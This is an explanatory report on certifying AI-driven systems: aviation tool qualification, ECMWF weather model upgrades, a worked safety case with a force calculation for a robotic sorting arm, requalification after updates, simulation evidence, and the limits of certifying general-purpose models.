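The evidence required for certification suits a small network with one job, such as finding the runway in a camera image. Its developers can list the relevant conditions (light, weather, approach angle, runway markings) and check that the data cover them. Nobody can make such a list for a model pretrained on general images and text. The permitted rate of catastrophic failures is also too low to verify with any feasible test.

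EASA leaves one promising route open, at least for AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need its own qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs, in which case the effort goes into the checker instead.

### Weather

No outside body certifies a weather model before a forecasting centre uses it. National weather services decide for themselves which models to use, and ECMWF answers to its member states. The World Meteorological Organization designates forecasting centres and has them exchange standard accuracy scores, but it does not approve individual versions of a model.

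Before an upgrade, ECMWF typically runs the new version in parallel with the current one and compares them on a scorecard that covers many variables, regions and lead times. National services can try the new output before the switch. The new version does not have to score better on every entry. If the two versions were equally good, about 20 of 400 independent entries would still differ significantly at the 5% level, so forecasters look for consistent patterns.

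This procedure has less legal force than a car's approval, but it produces better evidence. ECMWF can test a candidate on years of past weather and check every live forecast against observed weather within 15 days. The physics-based ensemble also keeps running alongside it, so forecasters can compare the two and fall back on the ensemble if needed. The scorecard is weakest on record-breaking weather and corrupted inputs, which need their own tests. A city that buys forecasts from a private company should ask for the same parallel run, because no law requires one.

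### A safety case for the sorting arm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In this example, the top-level claim is the sorting arm's reliability claim. The arm's speed limit and stop function are both in a small safety controller with its own sensors.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Depends mainly on | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
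| Injuries: less than one per million hours | Stop function with fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and measured contact forces | Safety controller | Hazards other than a blow, such as a sharp object in the gripper |
| Unintended contact: less than one per 10,000 hours | 1,800 staged reaches with a dummy hand, none touched | Safety controller | The estimate of how often people reach in |
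| Damage: fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks without damage | Large model | Whether the test objects match the factory's |
| Unfinished: fewer than 1 in 20 tasks | 59 tasks without a failure | Large model | Whether the test conditions match the factory's |
| No more injuries than the old arm | The same safety controller on both arms, and the old arm's record | Safety controller | Too few injuries to compare |
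| The arm stays in its operating domain | A scale, light sensors and a locked software version | Operator | People putting other things on the bench |

The injury sub-claim does not depend on how well the large model performs. In the worst case, the model swings the arm at every hand that reaches in. Even then, the arm can hit someone at full speed only if the stop function has failed, which happens less than once in 10 million hours. If the factory takes the arm out of service after the first such blow, these blows account for at most a tenth of the limit on injuries. Showing the same thing by testing the model would take millions of hours.

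Engineers can also assess the stop function's reliability without running it for 10 million hours. They can calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, duplicate the parts that matter, and check a few hundred lines of code by the traditional methods, which work well here even though they fail for the large model.

The speed limit is a second barrier. A standard approximation for the peak force when a robot hits a free hand is

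F = v × √(k / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

where v is the speed at which they meet, k is the stiffness of the hand, m₁ is the hand's effective mass and m₂ is the robot's. The usual values for a hand are 75,000 newtons per metre and 0.6 kg. If the arm's effective mass is 12 kg with its load, a collision at 1 metre per second gives about 207 newtons. The limit for a brief impact on the hand is 280 newtons, so the arm passes if the hand is still. A hand moving towards it at more than about 0.35 metres per second would push the force over the limit, so the speed limit can't replace the stop function. For a trapped hand the limit is only 140 newtons, and the controller needs a force limit as well.

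The injury argument is weakest where the original claim fails to exclude sharp objects. The claim allows the arm to handle rigid objects of less than 2 kg, which include kitchen knives, and a knife can cut someone at a very low force. The factory has to exclude sharp objects or put a guard around the bench. Writing out the argument exposes this problem, which more testing of the model would not have done.

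The contact sub-claim uses the earlier assumption that a hand reaches in during 1 task in 1,000. At 60 tasks an hour, a hand reaches in 600 times in 10,000 hours. To stay below one contact in that time, the arm must touch a hand in fewer than 1 in 600 reaches. By the rule of three, showing this takes 1,800 staged reaches without contact, or 30 hours of testing at one reach a minute. If people actually reach in five times as often, the evaluator needs 9,000 staged reaches.

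The safety controller cannot prevent broken cups or unfinished tasks, so the sub-claims about these failures depend on the large model. Gathering evidence for these sub-claims is feasible because it takes about 50 hours of tasks.

This structure is harder to build for a car because a safe fallback on a road has to recognise lanes, vehicles and people, which takes another learned model. The argument then depends on how often both models miss the same thing.

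A safety case can also be a formality. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed from the start that it was safe. An assessor should therefore ask the developer what result would have made it withdraw the claim. For the arm, the answer could be a single touch in the 1,800 staged reaches.

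### Does an update void the approval?

The National Academies take the strictest position. For uses such as fusion control and power grids, they want any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions to trigger requalification. Stanford Law School limits requalification to material changes, each of which needs regression tests, renewed validation and a documented decision.

At the other end, a Dutch proposal to the UN in October 2026 would have authorities certify a company's AI management system, which covers how the company handles data, develops and tests models, and controls changes. Authorities would then not have to repeat the approval for every model update.

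EU law lies in between. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk that calls for new protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The AI Act allows a system that keeps learning to change in ways its provider specified and had assessed in advance. RDW assesses how software updates affect an Article 39 exemption. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved a set of changes to Tesla's system, including a cut in the car's maximum margin over the speed limit from 50% to 10%.

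The evidence favors retesting after updates. Fine-tuning damaged π0.5, and a routine Waymo release had a fault that let cars pass school buses. A good development process makes such faults less likely, but it cannot show that a particular version is free of them. But requiring full approval for every update would delay repairs, and a fault as serious as Waymo's should not have to wait six months for a fix.

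A safety case offers a reasonable compromise, because it shows which evidence an update affects. If the sorting arm gets a new model, the stop function's failure rate stays the same, as long as the model cannot change the safety controller's settings. The factory then repeats the 50 hours of tasks and a sample of the staged reaches. A car company can't isolate the change as easily, so it would have to rerun the cases that failed before, test on new cases that the developers have not seen, and release the update to a few cars first.

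### Should simulated evidence count?

Regulators have mostly accepted simulation as evidence, under certain conditions. The United Nations rule for driver assistance already includes principles for judging whether a simulator is credible. For automated driving, a June 2026 amendment proposed that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Whether simulation may replace a physical test is harder to settle. Britain and the European Commission have proposed one approach, and OICA, the car manufacturers' association, has proposed another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates have not yet decided how to grade credibility, how large the safety margins should be or what qualifications assessors need.

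The case for simulation is strong because no authority will put children in front of a moving car, and a track test covers a few dozen situations at most. But the manufacturer often builds the simulator, and a learned simulator can have the same blind spots as the driving policy it is used to test.

A safety margin set by conformal prediction can deal with part of this. Suppose a car has to stop at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian. The assessor runs each of 99 braking tests both on a track with a dummy and in simulation, and records how much the simulator overstates the remaining gap. If the 95th smallest of these errors is 0.4 metres, a simulated run should pass only if the gap is at least 1.4 metres. In a new test of the same kind, the simulator will overstate the gap by more than 0.4 metres about 5% of the time.

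The margin holds only for tests like those 99, so it does not apply to ice if all of them took place on dry asphalt. It also leaves that 5%, which is far too much for a claim about deaths. Simulated evidence should therefore count fully when it reveals a failure, but count towards approval only for conditions in which somebody has compared the simulator with reality. Simulated evidence should not be the only support for a very low failure rate.

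### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

Most existing rules apply to a specific use. EASA asks for a system's intended function, the limits of its operating domain and what it should not be used for. ISO 10218 has a separate part on the application because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a saw. Stanford Law School similarly argues for assessing the whole system, since sensor placement, delay or payload can change the effect of the same model output. The EU AI Act places some duties on developers of general-purpose models, mainly documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment. Meeting them does not get a model approved to control a robot.

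The argument for certifying components is mainly about cost. If 200 small companies adapt the same base model, each has to repeat similar tests, and most know less about the model than its developer does. British officials have put forward a version of this for cars, in which an authority would approve a driving system as a separate unit that several manufacturers could install, avoiding repeated assessments. But they also note that the requirements are hard to divide, that the supplier may withhold information from the car maker, and that legal responsibility becomes unclear. Their suggested solution still includes validation in the actual vehicle.

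Unlike a driving system, a general robot model has no defined job. Until somebody chooses an operating domain for it, there is no agreed list of failures to count and no set of conditions to sample from, so certifying it as "99.9% reliable" would be meaningless.

An independent body could still certify narrower facts about a base model, such as which data it was trained on, whether the developer protects the weights from tampering, and how the model scored on a stated set of tests. A company that adapts the model could reuse that evidence in its own safety case, but it would still have to test its own robot with the gripper and bench it uses.
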